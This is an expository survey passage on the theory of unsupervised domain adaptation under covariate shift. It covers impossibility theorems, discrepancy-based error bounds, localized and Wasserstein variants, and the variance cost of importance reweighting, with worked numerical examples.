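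The source inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. Their label is 1 below 0.1, 0 between 0.1 and 0.3, and 1 above 0.3. The target inputs are uniform on [0, 0.1]. The best threshold for the source is 0.3, with an error of 0.1, while "always 1" has an error of 0.2. A learner that ignores the target inputs therefore chooses 0.3 and predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting puts all the weight on source inputs below 0.1, which have the label 1, so the learner predicts 1 there.

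| | Example 7: target labels all 1 | Example 8: target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Half the divergence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Target error without reweighting | 1 | 0 |
| Target error with reweighting (large samples) | 0 | 1 |

The learner's data are the same in both examples, so nothing in them can show whether to reweight.

Example 8 violates covariate shift, because inputs below 0.1 have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. This makes it an unfair test of reweighting, which normally assumes covariate shift. In the proof of their theorem on small λ, Ben David and colleagues fix this by placing the source below 0.1 on the odd-numbered points of a fine grid and the target on the even-numbered ones. The supports are then disjoint and covariate shift holds, but thresholds can hardly distinguish the source from the target. The change also makes the density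 ratio infinite at every target point, so the counterexample applies to methods that match the probabilities of whole regions. If the supports overlap and the learner knows the exact density ratios, reweighting gives the right target error on average, though the variance may be high.

### Sample sizes that grow with the domain

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) studied a setting where the source covers the target well. They kept covariate shift and required each input's source probability to be at least half its target probability, so the density ratio never exceeds 2. The learner also knows that the target labels are either all 0 or all 1, so a single labelled target example would be enough to solve the task.

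*Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the full proof. Take N possible inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0, in no particular pattern. The source is uniform on all N inputs, and the target is uniform on one of the two halves. The learner has to find out which half it is. A labelled source example helps only if the same input also appears in the target sample. With s source examples and t target inputs, the expected number of such matches is st/N. With a billion possible inputs and 1,000 from each domain, the expected number is 0.001, so the learner nearly always has to guess.

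The calculation is the one behind the birthday paradox, and it leads to a square root. For ε + δ < 1/2, no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

s + t < min{ √(N ln 2), √(N ln(1/(2(ε + δ)))) } − 1.

When ε + δ = 1/4, the right-hand side is about 0.83√N, or about 26,000 for a billion inputs. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, N is 2^784 and the right-hand side is nearly 10^118.

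The difficulty is finding out which inputs the target favours. A learner that knew the density ratios could discard every source example with a ratio of 0 and get the answer from any remaining example. The theorem therefore implies that estimating the density ratio at every point requires impractically large samples in general.

Whether the learner can succeed also depends on which domain its prior knowledge describes. Here the learner knows a small class that fits the target perfectly but has an error of 1/2 on the source. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, contrasts this with knowing a small class that fits the source perfectly. Under covariate shift with a density ratio of at most 2, any predictor's target error is at most twice its source error, so a learner with this knowledge can drive both errors towards 0 using source data alone. The guarantee is much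 weaker if the best achievable source error is not 0. For example, with a source error of 10% and a density ratio of up to 10, the bound on target error is 100%, which is vacuous.

Real labels follow patterns, so Urner also proves a version of the lower bound for smooth labelling rules. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least 1/L apart. The bound still holds, with (L + 1)^d in place of N. For d = 20 and L = 9, (L + 1)^d is 10^20, and the learner needs at least 8.3 billion examples when ε + δ = 1/4. Smoothness makes the requirement finite for continuous inputs, but it still grows exponentially with d.

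### Assumptions that restore guarantees

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) states that under covariate shift, a guarantee needs either overlap between source and target inputs or a labelling function of known form. The two concentric spheres are an example of the second, since the learner knows that a plane through the centre separates the labels.

Ben-David and Urner took the first option in *Domain adaptation-can quantity compensate for quality?* (2014). Their learner gives each target input the label of its nearest source example. Divide the unit cube in d dimensions into boxes of side γ, and suppose that no box has more than K times as much probability under T as under S. Let φ(r) be the target probability of inputs that have a differently labelled input within distance r. With m source examples, the expected target error is at most

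φ(γ√d) + K / (e·m·γ^d).

If the box containing a target input also contains a source example, the nearest source example is at most γ√d away, so that example's label can be wrong only for the inputs that φ counts. The other term bounds the target probability of boxes without any source example. A box with source probability p contributes at most K·p(1 − p)^m ≤ K/(em), so the 1/γ^d boxes together contribute at most K/(emγ^d).

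With two measurements, K = 2, boxes of side 0.01 and 100,000 source examples, the term for empty boxes is about 0.074. With 20 measurements, reaching the same value would require 10^21 examples, even with larger boxes of side 0.1. More source examples can therefore compensate for lower-quality data, but only if the data effectively have few dimensions.

Unlabelled target inputs can replace most of the labelled source examples. Ben-David and Urner proved this for a learner given a class H that contains a perfect predictor for the target. On a finite domain, with covariate shift and a bounded density ratio, the learner discards every source example whose input is absent from the target sample and then minimises the training error over H. The number of labels it needs depends on the VC dimension and the density ratio but not on N. However, it needs on the order of N log N unlabelled inputs,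 far above the lower bound of order √N for the two samples together.

A learner sometimes needs target inputs even when the source covers the target. Urner considers a learner that must output a linear classifier, perhaps because users need a simple rule. Three points lie on a line, with the label 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, and the source gives each a probability of 1/3. The target is uniform on the middle point and one of the ends. No linear classifier labels all three points correctly, but one can label the middle point and either end correctly. Without target inputs, the learner cannot determine which end it can safely misclassify, and a wrong choice gives a target error of 1/2.

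Stronger assumptions can greatly reduce the need for target data. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) gives a method for adapting kernel models, which make predictions from the similarity between inputs, to an unknown covariate shift. With 10,000 source examples, the method needs roughly 22 unlabelled target inputs for a severe shift and 464 for a mild one. The mild shift needs more because the source data then support a more accurate predictor, and a small target sample would limit that accuracy. These numbers do not contradict the square-root lower bound, because similar inputs carry information about each other here, while in Urner's construction only exact matches do.

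### Whether the bad cases are rare

To prove an impossibility theorem, it is enough to find, for each learner, one labelling on which it does badly. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that such worst-case analysis gives too much weight to cases that are "hard but rare". They assume covariate shift and a known probability distribution over tasks, and judge a learner by its average target error. The best learner then computes the probability of each labelling function given the data, and gives each target input its most probable label.

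For the interleaved points, suppose the target labels match the source labels in 99% of tasks and are all 1 in the rest. "Always 0" is then the best predictor, with an average error of 1%. If the two labellings are equally likely, no learner can average better than 50%. Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty about the target labels by their average entropy given the data, and prove that this entropy sets a lower limit on any learner's error. The limit equals the lowest achievable error of 50% when the labellings are equally likely, but is only about 0.2% in the 99% case, where the lowest achievable error is 1%.

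The objection is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but it replaces an assumption about the task with an assumption about how often each kind of task occurs. The learner cannot check the 99% figure against its own data, because the data look the same under both labellings. Justifying the figure would require labels from many earlier target domains and an argument that the new domain is similar to them.

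The bad cases can also be ordinary functions. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare sin x with an approximation to it, its Taylor polynomial of degree 9. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Both are smooth, so assuming smoothness would not exclude either. They prove that if two functions differ by ε_W (root mean square) on the training range, and the n observations have noise of standard deviation σ, then no test can identify the right function with a guaranteed probability above Φ(√n·ε_W/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a difference of 0.01, noise of 1 and 100 observations, the limit is 52%. It rises towards 100% with more data, whereas the interleaved points remain indistinguishable for any sample size.

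Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network on noiseless values of sin x for x between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% in that range and 156% between π and 3π. When they gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. The training error did not show which network would extrapolate. The second network did so because its inputs built in the correct assumption that the function is periodic.

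### What the theorems rule out

The 2010 theorems show that no learner without target labels can guarantee success on every task with covariate shift and a small divergence, or on every task with covariate shift and a small λ. The 2012 result shows that if the learner's prior knowledge concerns only the target, no guarantee can hold with a sample size that depends only on the VC dimension, the accuracy and a bound on the density ratio. Better algorithms or more computing power cannot overcome these limits, though a particular model may still succeed on a particular target.

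The proofs assume that the learner must answer for every target input and sees no target labels. They therefore do not apply directly to learners that may decline to answer. One target label would be enough to identify the correct labelling if the 100 target points could only be all 1 or all 0, but if every labelling is possible, the learner would still have to guess the other 99.

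## Divergences matched to the loss and the predictor

The impossibility theorems do not rule out bounds tighter than the basic one. The HΔH-divergence works only for the 0-1 loss, and it is determined by the worst pair of predictors in H, even if no learner would choose either. Later work replaced it with quantities that depend on the loss, the learner's predictor, or both.

### The discrepancy distance

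Mansour and colleagues extended the divergence to other losses. Let ε_S(h,h′) now stand for the expected loss of h under S when h′ supplies the labels, and ε_T(h,h′) for the same quantity under T. The discrepancy distance is

disc(S,T) = max over h, h′ in H of |ε_S(h,h′) − ε_T(h,h′)|.

For the 0-1 loss, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence, but its definition also covers regression. Suppose the predictors are lines through the origin, h(x) = wx, with slopes between −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference. The loss between two lines with slopes w and w′ is (w − w′)²x² at input x, and (w − w′)² is at most 4, so the discrepancy is four times the difference between the average x² in the two domains. If the source inputs are 1 and 3 with equal probability and the target input is always 2, these averages are 5 and 4, and the discrepancy is 4. If both averages were 4, the discrepancy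 would be 0, even if the source never produced the input 2.

A learner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, as with the HΔH-divergence. Mansour and colleagues bound the sampling error using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the predictors in H can fit random noise on a given sample. This complexity depends on the data as well as on H, so it can give a smaller error term than the VC dimension.

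### A bound with two best predictors

Mansour and colleagues also removed λ from the bound. Let h_S* be the predictor in H with the lowest source error and h_T* the one with the lowest target error. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h,h_S*) + disc(S,T) + ε_S(h_S*,h_T*).

The proof starts with the loss between h and h_T* on the target and replaces it with the same loss on the source, which adds at most disc(S,T) to the bound. It then uses the triangle inequality to bound the source loss by the sum of the loss between h and h_S* and the loss between h_S* and h_T*. The square loss does not obey the triangle inequality, since an error of 2 gives a loss of 4 while two errors of 1 give a total loss of only 2. Regression with the square loss therefore needs separate theorems.

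If S and T are identical, the bound for the best predictor in H equals that predictor's true error, while the HΔH bound is three times that error. If S and T differ, either bound can be lower. The table uses the two hospitals again, with H containing only "always healthy" and "infected if fever".

| Shift | Predictor | Error at B | HΔH bound | Bound with h_S* and h_T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Always "healthy" | 8% | 28.5% | 18.5% |
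| Label shift | Always "healthy" | 20% | 38% | 36% |
| Label shift | "Infected" if fever | 12% | 43.5% | 49.5% |

Under covariate shift, "always healthy" is the best predictor at both hospitals, so the new bound is its 8% error at B plus the discrepancy of 10.5%. In the last row, "infected if fever" is already the best predictor for B, but the bound adds its disagreement with the best predictor for A, and then the disagreement between the best predictors for A and B. Both terms are the same 13.5% of A's patients, so the bound counts that disagreement twice.

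In lecture slides, Mohri later strengthened the theorem of Mansour and colleagues by replacing h_S* and h_T* with whichever pair of predictors in H gives the lowest total. Using "infected if fever" for both lowers the last bound to 22.5%. This version is never worse than the HΔH bound, because both predictors can be the best joint predictor. However, finding the best pair requires target labels. Without them, a learner can estimate the discrepancy and ε_S(h,h_S*), but not the terms that involve h_T*.

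### Choosing weights to minimise the discrepancy

Because the discrepancy needs no labels, a learner can try to reduce it by reweighting the source data. Mansour and colleagues proposed this procedure:

1. Collect labelled source points s_1, …, s_m and a sample of unlabelled target points.
2. Assign each source point s_i a weight z_i of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. Choose the weights that minimise the discrepancy between the weighted source sample and the target sample.
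4. Train on the source labels, multiplying the loss on each s_i by z_i.

The optimisation in step 3 depends on the loss. For the 0-1 loss it is a linear program, with constraints for every way a disagreement region can divide the sample. Listing all the labellings that half-spaces in d dimensions can produce takes time of order (m + n)^(2d), where n is the number of target points. For 2,000 points in 10 dimensions, that is about 10^66. On a line, if no target point lies to the left of every source point, a simple solution gives each source point a weight equal to the share of target points between it and the next source point to its right. The smallest achievable discrepancy is then the largest share of target points in any region without source points.

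For linear regression with the square loss, the weights should bring the average of xxᵀ, the matrix of products of input coordinates, as close as possible to its value on the target. The distance between the two matrices is the largest absolute eigenvalue of their difference. Finding the weights is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. In an experiment with 16 dimensions and several thousand points, solving it took about 15 seconds.

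In the example with lines through the origin, weights of 5/8 on the input 1 and 3/8 on the input 3 bring the average x² to 4 and the discrepancy to 0. Suppose the true rule is y = w₀x in both domains and the learner uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty βw² to the average loss. With β = 1, training on the unweighted source gives a slope of 0.83w₀, while training on the weighted source gives 0.8w₀, the same slope that labelled target data would give. Density ratios could not give these weights, since the source never produces the input 2.

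Mansour and colleagues prove a general version for kernel methods with a penalty of strength β. If H contains the target's labelling rule and the source points follow the same rule, training on the source instead of the target changes the loss at any input by at most a constant times √(disc/β), where disc is the discrepancy between the two samples.

They also tested the method on thresholds. The source and target inputs were normal with means of −1 and 1, respectively, and a standard deviation of 2. The true label was 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. Training on the source put the cut-off at −1, which misclassifies half of the target. Training on the weighted source moved it to 1, where the target error is about 16%.

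Minimising the discrepancy does not control the rest of the bound. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* points out that reweighting can raise λ by an arbitrary amount, and that a learner without target labels would not detect the increase. In Example 8 of Ben-David and colleagues, reweighting lowers half the divergence from 0.9 to 0 but raises λ from 0.1 to 1.

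### Including the labels

The discrepancy can be large when the loss of every predictor is nearly the same in both domains, and it can be 0 when the labelling rules conflict. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, avoid both problems with the Y-discrepancy,

disc_Y(S,T) = sup over h in H of |ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)|,

where sup, the supremum, is the maximum or the limit that the values approach. It follows at once that ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + disc_Y(S,T), with no λ. In the earlier example with true thresholds of 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target, the Y-discrepancy is 0.3. The bound for a predictor with threshold 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.3, its true target error.

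A learner without target labels cannot estimate the Y-discrepancy. If both domains share a labelling rule in H, the ordinary discrepancy is an upper bound on the Y-discrepancy, because its maximum over h′ includes that rule.

The Y-discrepancy is still useful for analysing how much old data to keep when a distribution drifts over time. Suppose one example arrives per step and the Y-discrepancy between consecutive steps is at most Δ. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that training on the latest m examples gives an excess loss of order √(d/m) + mΔ, where d is the VC dimension. A larger m reduces the sampling error but makes the examples older on average. The best m is of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the excess loss is then of order (dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10 and Δ = 0.000001, ignoring constants, this gives about 20,000 examples and an excess loss of about 2%.

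### Weights that depend on the predictor

Discrepancy minimisation chooses one set of weights for the worst pair of predictors in H and uses it for every predictor. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, find this too conservative, because the learner might never consider either member of that pair. They let the weights vary with the predictor h, so that the weighted source loss of each h is as close as possible to its target loss.

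The target loss is unknown, so the learner uses a set H″ of candidates for the target's labelling rule, made up of the predictors whose loss on the weighted source sample is below some limit. For each predictor h, it computes the largest and smallest target loss h could have if a member of H″ supplied the labels, and chooses weights that make h's source loss equal to the midpoint. It then minimises this midpoint plus a penalty on complex predictors.

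Suppose H″ contains the lines with slopes from 0.4 to 0.6 and the target input is always 2. A line with slope 0.5 has a squared loss between 0 and 0.04 against these lines, so the midpoint is 0.02. A line with slope 0.9 has a loss between 0.36 and 1, so the midpoint is 0.68. The learner can calculate these midpoints from unlabelled target inputs alone, but it cannot check whether any line in H″ is close to the target's true rule.

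For each h in H and each candidate in H″, take the difference between the target loss of h measured against the candidate and the weighted source loss of h. The generalized discrepancy is the largest of these differences. For a common family of regression losses, Cortes and colleagues prove that some limit on H″ gives a guarantee at least as good as that of discrepancy minimisation. They suggest using a small labelled target sample to choose the right limit, which depends on the target labels. Their method outperformed discrepancy minimisation in several experiments.

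### One worst predictor instead of two

The proof of the basic bound needs to control only how often h disagrees with the best joint predictor h*. The learner knows h, so there is no need to take the worst case over both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore keep h fixed and define the disparity discrepancy as

d_h(S,T) = sup over h′ in H of [ε_T(h,h′) − ε_S(h,h′)].

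The bound becomes ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_h(S,T) + λ. The definition of d_h(S,T) has no absolute value because the bound only has to account for disagreements that become more common in the target. A learner can estimate d_h(S,T) without labels by searching for a single predictor that agrees with h on source inputs and disagrees with it on target inputs. λ is still unknown. In 2026, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* showed that a different training objective can also remove the source error from this bound, up to a small error.

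Neural networks usually give each possible label a score and predict the label with the highest score. The margin of a label is half the difference between its score and the highest score among the other labels. Zhang and colleagues use a margin loss that is 1 if the margin is 0 or less, falls linearly as the margin grows, and is 0 once the margin reaches a chosen τ. If the correct label has a score of 0.7, the next highest score is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.5.

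Their margin disparity discrepancy treats the labels predicted by the learner's network as correct, and measures the largest increase from source to target in any scoring function's margin loss against those labels. The network's target error is at most the sum of this discrepancy, the network's margin loss on the source and a margin version of λ. Margin loss is not symmetric, so the theorem of Mansour and colleagues does not cover it.

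For a fixed class of scoring functions, the main sampling terms are proportional to 1/τ, so they shrink as τ grows. But a larger τ also means that more correct predictions are counted as partly wrong, which may make the source loss too large for a useful bound. The margin version of λ is as hard to estimate as the original.

### Ignoring predictors that fail on the source

The disparity discrepancy still takes the worst case over every h′ in H, including predictors with very high source error. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, restrict the search to H_r, the predictors with a source error of at most r. Their localized discrepancy is

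disc_r(S,T) = sup over h, h′ in H_r of [ε_T(h,h′) − ε_S(h,h′)].

For any r greater than λ and any h in H_r, they prove that ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + disc_r(S,T) + λ. Because r is greater than λ, H_r contains the best joint predictor.

This example is adapted from theirs. One domain is uniform on [0, 1] and the other on [0.4, 0.6]. The true threshold is 0.5 in both. H contains thresholds and reversed thresholds, which output 1 below the cut-off. The learner has found the correct threshold, so its source error, its target error and λ are all 0. Each number below is therefore also the bound on the learner's target error.

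| Quantity | Narrow source, wide target | Wide source, narrow target |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y-discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Disparity discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Localized discrepancy, r = 0.02 | 0 | 0.16 |

The discrepancy is 0.8 because thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 disagree on the whole narrow domain but on only a fifth of the wide one. Fixing one predictor at 0.5 reduces the discrepancy to 0.4. When the source is the narrow domain, this remaining 0.4 comes from a reversed threshold. Localization excludes that threshold because it makes many errors on the source.

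Only the localized discrepancy changes when the source and target are swapped. If the source is wide, the thresholds 0.48 and 0.52 each have a source error of 0.02, and they disagree on 4% of the source but 20% of the target, a difference of 0.16. If the source is narrow, a threshold with a source error of at most 0.02 is within 0.004 of the correct one, and any two such thresholds disagree less often in the target than in the source. This fits the intuition that data near the boundary are the most useful for finding it.

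A second example shows how much localization can reduce the discrepancy. The source is an equal mixture of normal distributions with means −10 and 8, the target has means −8 and 10, and every standard deviation is 1. The best threshold is −1 for the source and 1 for the target. The ordinary discrepancy is at least 0.68, but the localized discrepancy is below 0.001 for suitable r. The learner only has to put its threshold in the wide gap between the clusters, so moving each cluster by 2 hardly matters.

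*Best-Effort Adaptation (2023)* objects that learners without target labels cannot estimate local discrepancies, which would make these bounds useless for designing algorithms. This objection is too strong for the version here, since source labels determine H_r once the learner has chosen r. The learner still cannot check whether r is greater than λ, and choosing a large r to be safe gives a larger discrepancy.

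Dong and colleagues argue more broadly that existing discrepancies, including those that take H into account, do not fully capture the problem. The interleaved points from the impossibility proofs support this. For any fixed r, the localized discrepancy is the same under both labellings of the target, but λ differs.

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that the ordinary discrepancy is hard to compute in general. It also gave efficient tests for a localized version that compares the learner's predictor only with its neighbours in H. For example, suppose the source inputs are Gaussian and the true rule outputs 1 on an intersection of half-spaces. A predictor of the same form with low enough source error must then have nearly the right boundary, so it is enough to check that the target does not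 put too much probability near the predictor's own boundary. This check takes polynomial time.

### Wasserstein distance

Unlike the discrepancies above, the Wasserstein distance W(S,T) directly measures how far apart the inputs are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn S into T. For the alternating strips, total variation is 1 but W(S,T) is only 0.01, because shifting each source strip by its own width gives the target.

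A bound based on this distance has to assume that predictions change gradually. Suppose each predictor in H outputs a real number and is K-Lipschitz, which means that moving an input by a distance r changes the output by at most Kr. Suppose also that the loss is the absolute difference. If an input moves by r, the difference between two predictors changes by at most 2Kr. Moving the source inputs onto the target inputs as cheaply as possible therefore changes the expected difference by at most 2K·W(S,T). Using this in the middle step of the original proof gives

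ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K·W(S,T) + λ,

where λ now uses the absolute loss. Redko and colleagues list several Wasserstein bounds, all of which contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels.

The Lipschitz assumption excludes ordinary thresholds, which jump from 0 to 1. In the example with the narrow and wide domains, W(S,T) is 0.2. A smoothed threshold that rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.1 has K = 10, so the Wasserstein term is 4 and the bound is vacuous. If the threshold rises over an interval of width 1, K = 1 and the term is 0.4.

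The Wasserstein distance also does not depend on H. In the example with lines through the origin, every source input is at distance 1 from the target input, so W(S,T) = 1 and, with K = 1, the Wasserstein term is 2. The discrepancy for the absolute loss is 0, however, because the average input is 2 in both domains. A learner can estimate W(S,T) from unlabelled inputs, but in d dimensions the estimation error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for n inputs. In 20 dimensions, halving the error can take about a million times as much data.

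### Training a critic to find the worst disagreement

For neural networks, researchers usually estimate a quantity like the disparity discrepancy by training a second network, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree on target inputs. Apart from sampling error, any one critic gives a lower limit on the supremum over all critics. A poor critic can therefore make a bound look tighter than it is, as with the proxy A-distance.

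Existing methods train the critic by minimising smooth losses, because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that the losses they examined are not Bayes consistent, meaning that a critic can minimise them without maximising the true discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on its form.

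To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the first network wherever the target density is higher than the source density. With ten classes and equal weight on the source and target terms, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement loss disagrees only where the target density is more than 1.8 times the source density. Under the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues, the factor is 9. Both critics therefore miss disagreements that should count towards the discrepancy.

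Marchant and colleagues designed a disagreement loss that is consistent when combined with the usual cross-entropy loss on source inputs. It gave a larger discrepancy than existing losses in almost 80% of the scenarios tested across several collections of image-classification tasks. Its advantage was greater when they chose the target data adversarially. Larger estimates raise the bound but make it more trustworthy. Consistency does not guarantee that training a particular network will find the maximum discrepancy, because the proof allows the critic to be any function.

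## Reweighting source data and the cost in variance

Discrepancies limit how far target error can exceed source error. Under covariate shift, a learner that knows the density ratio can estimate target error directly from source data, without a divergence or λ term. The estimate is right on average, but if the domains differ in many features, it can vary so much from sample to sample that even a million examples are of little use.

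### An unbiased estimate of target error

Write w(x) for the density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x), and ℓ_h(x) for the expected loss of a predictor h at the input x. Under covariate shift ℓ_h(x) is the same in both domains, so

E_{x∼S}[w(x) ℓ_h(x)] = ∫ p_S(x) · (p_T(x)/p_S(x)) · ℓ_h(x) dx = ∫ p_T(x) ℓ_h(x) dx = ε_T(h).

The learner multiplies the loss on each source example by its weight and averages the results. For any h chosen in advance, the expected value of this average equals the target error. This is importance sampling, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) analysed it as a way to train models under covariate shift.

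The density p_S(x) cancels only where it is above 0, so the weighted average leaves out target inputs that the source never produces. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that such gaps in support are typical of many high-dimensional problems.

### The second moment of the weights

Even with full support, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), measured this danger by the second moment of the weights,

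V = E_{x∼S}[w(x)²] = E_{x∼T}[w(x)].

The average weight under S is always 1, so the variance of the weights is V − 1. The logarithm of V is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between T and S, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of a single weighted loss is at most V.

If no weight exceeds M, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the weighted error of a fixed predictor and its target error by M√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. This treats every example as if it might have the largest weight. Cortes and colleagues obtain a better bound from Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account:

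ε_T(h) ≤ weighted training error + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2V ln(1/δ)/m).

Suppose patients over 80 make up 1% of A's patients and 20% of B's, and the hospitals' patients are otherwise alike. Patients over 80 then have a weight of 20 and everyone else about 0.81, so M is 20 but V is 4.6. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 27 percentage points and Bernstein's gives 5.7. Adding ln|H| to each ln(1/δ) makes the Bernstein bound hold for all predictors in a finite class H at once.

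Often no largest weight exists. Cortes and colleagues proved that a finite V is still enough. If every weight is positive, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ weighted training error + 2^(5/4) · √V · ( (p ln(2em/p) + ln(4/δ)) / m )^(3/8),

where p is the pseudo-dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to real-valued losses. The exponent 3/8 replaces the usual 1/2, so halving the last term takes more than six times as much data instead of about four. For p = 10, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.19 when V = 1, and the bound is vacuous once V exceeds about 29.

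Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on V is not just a weakness in the proof of the upper bound. Suppose the weights are bounded, the sample is large enough, and H contains a predictor that is always wrong. Then, with at least a fixed positive probability, the weighted error of some predictor in H is off by at least √((V − 1)/(4m)).

### Effective sample size

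The effective sample size expresses the same cost as a number of examples. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, define it as a fraction of the sample,

(Σ w_i)² / (m Σ w_i²),

and prove that this fraction approaches 1/V as the sample grows. So m weighted source examples are worth roughly m/V examples from the target. For the two hospitals, with weights of 1.78 for fever and 0.88 for no fever, V is 1.09, and 100,000 patients from A are worth about 91,000 from B.

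That is a small price for one feature, but the price multiplies across independent features. Let S be a standard normal distribution in many dimensions, and let T be the same distribution with its mean moved to μ. Then

w(x) = exp(μ·x − |μ|²/2) and V = exp(−|μ|²) · E_{x∼S}[exp(2μ·x)] = exp(|μ|²).

A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in one coordinate gives V = 1.09, as in the hospital example. The same shift in each of 100 coordinates gives |μ|² = 9 and V of about 8,100, so a million source examples are worth about 120 target examples. In this case, half of the target's probability lies in a region that contains only 0.13% of source examples. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature can never reduce V, whether or not the feature helps predict the label.

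Computing the effective sample size from the learner's own data may not reveal the problem. In this example, half of V comes from inputs with a source probability of about one in a billion. A sample of a million almost certainly contains none of them, so its weights look too even, and the computed effective sample size will usually be several times too high.

V can also overstate the difficulty, because the variance may come mostly from events too rare to affect a typical sample. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that, in a fairly general setting, the necessary and sufficient sample size is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln w(x) under T. Here D is |μ|²/2 = 4.5 and exp(D) is about 90, the square root of V. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), V determines the sample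 size needed for a small mean squared error, but a sample size determined by D can give a moderate average absolute error even if V is infinite.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for the probability of an event, in which D compares S with the part of T where the event occurs. If h makes mistakes on 5% of target inputs, spread evenly, the 90 is multiplied by 20 to give 1,800. Estimates start to work at around 1,800 examples, but an accurate estimate takes many more. In 1,000 coordinates, even exp(D) is about 3.5 × 10^19.

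A difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means. If S and T are normal distributions on a line, V is finite only when the target's variance is less than twice the source's. Cortes and colleagues consider a source with a standard deviation of 1 and a target with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. Among m source points, the most extreme has a weight of order m^0.99, so a few points determine which predictor the learner chooses. In their two-dimensional classification experiment, weighted training still had an error near 50% after 5,000 examples when the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's. At 0.75 times, where V is finite, the error fell fairly quickly.

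### Trading variance for bias

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. This lowers the variance of the weighted average but makes it underestimate the target error, because mistakes on inputs with large weights count for less. The table shows both effects for the shift in 100 coordinates.

| Cap on the weights | Second moment | Largest possible underestimate of target error |
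|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 185 | 14 percentage points |
| 100 | 24 | 37 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.9 | 65 percentage points |

The underestimate reaches these values only if h is wrong on every input whose weight was clipped, but a learner without target labels cannot rule that out. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. The researchers expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they result from estimation errors.

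Learning was faster when the examples were sorted by weight, divided into groups and each given its group's average weight. With one example per group, this is ordinary weighting, and with a single group it is unweighted training. The number of groups was chosen by cross-validation.

One can also flatten the weights by raising each to a power γ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, the flattened weights, rescaled to average 1, are the correct weights for a target with mean γμ. Taking square roots lowers V from 8,100 to 9.5, but the learner then estimates its error on a distribution whose mean is halfway between those of S and T.

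Self-normalization divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by m. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces a bias that disappears as the sample grows. With the shift in 1,000 coordinates, a typical weight is e^(−45), so the ordinary estimates of a predictor's error and accuracy are usually both close to 0. The self-normalized estimates add up to 1, but a handful of examples still determine them. Cortes and colleagues proved that if V is finite, the ordinary and self-normalized weights are close with high probability in large samples.

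### Estimating the density ratio

The bounds above treat w(x) as known, but in practice the learner must estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Most methods estimate the ratio directly, which avoids estimating the two densities and dividing one by the other. Density estimation is hard in itself, as *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* points out, and dividing by a small, badly estimated density magnifies the error.

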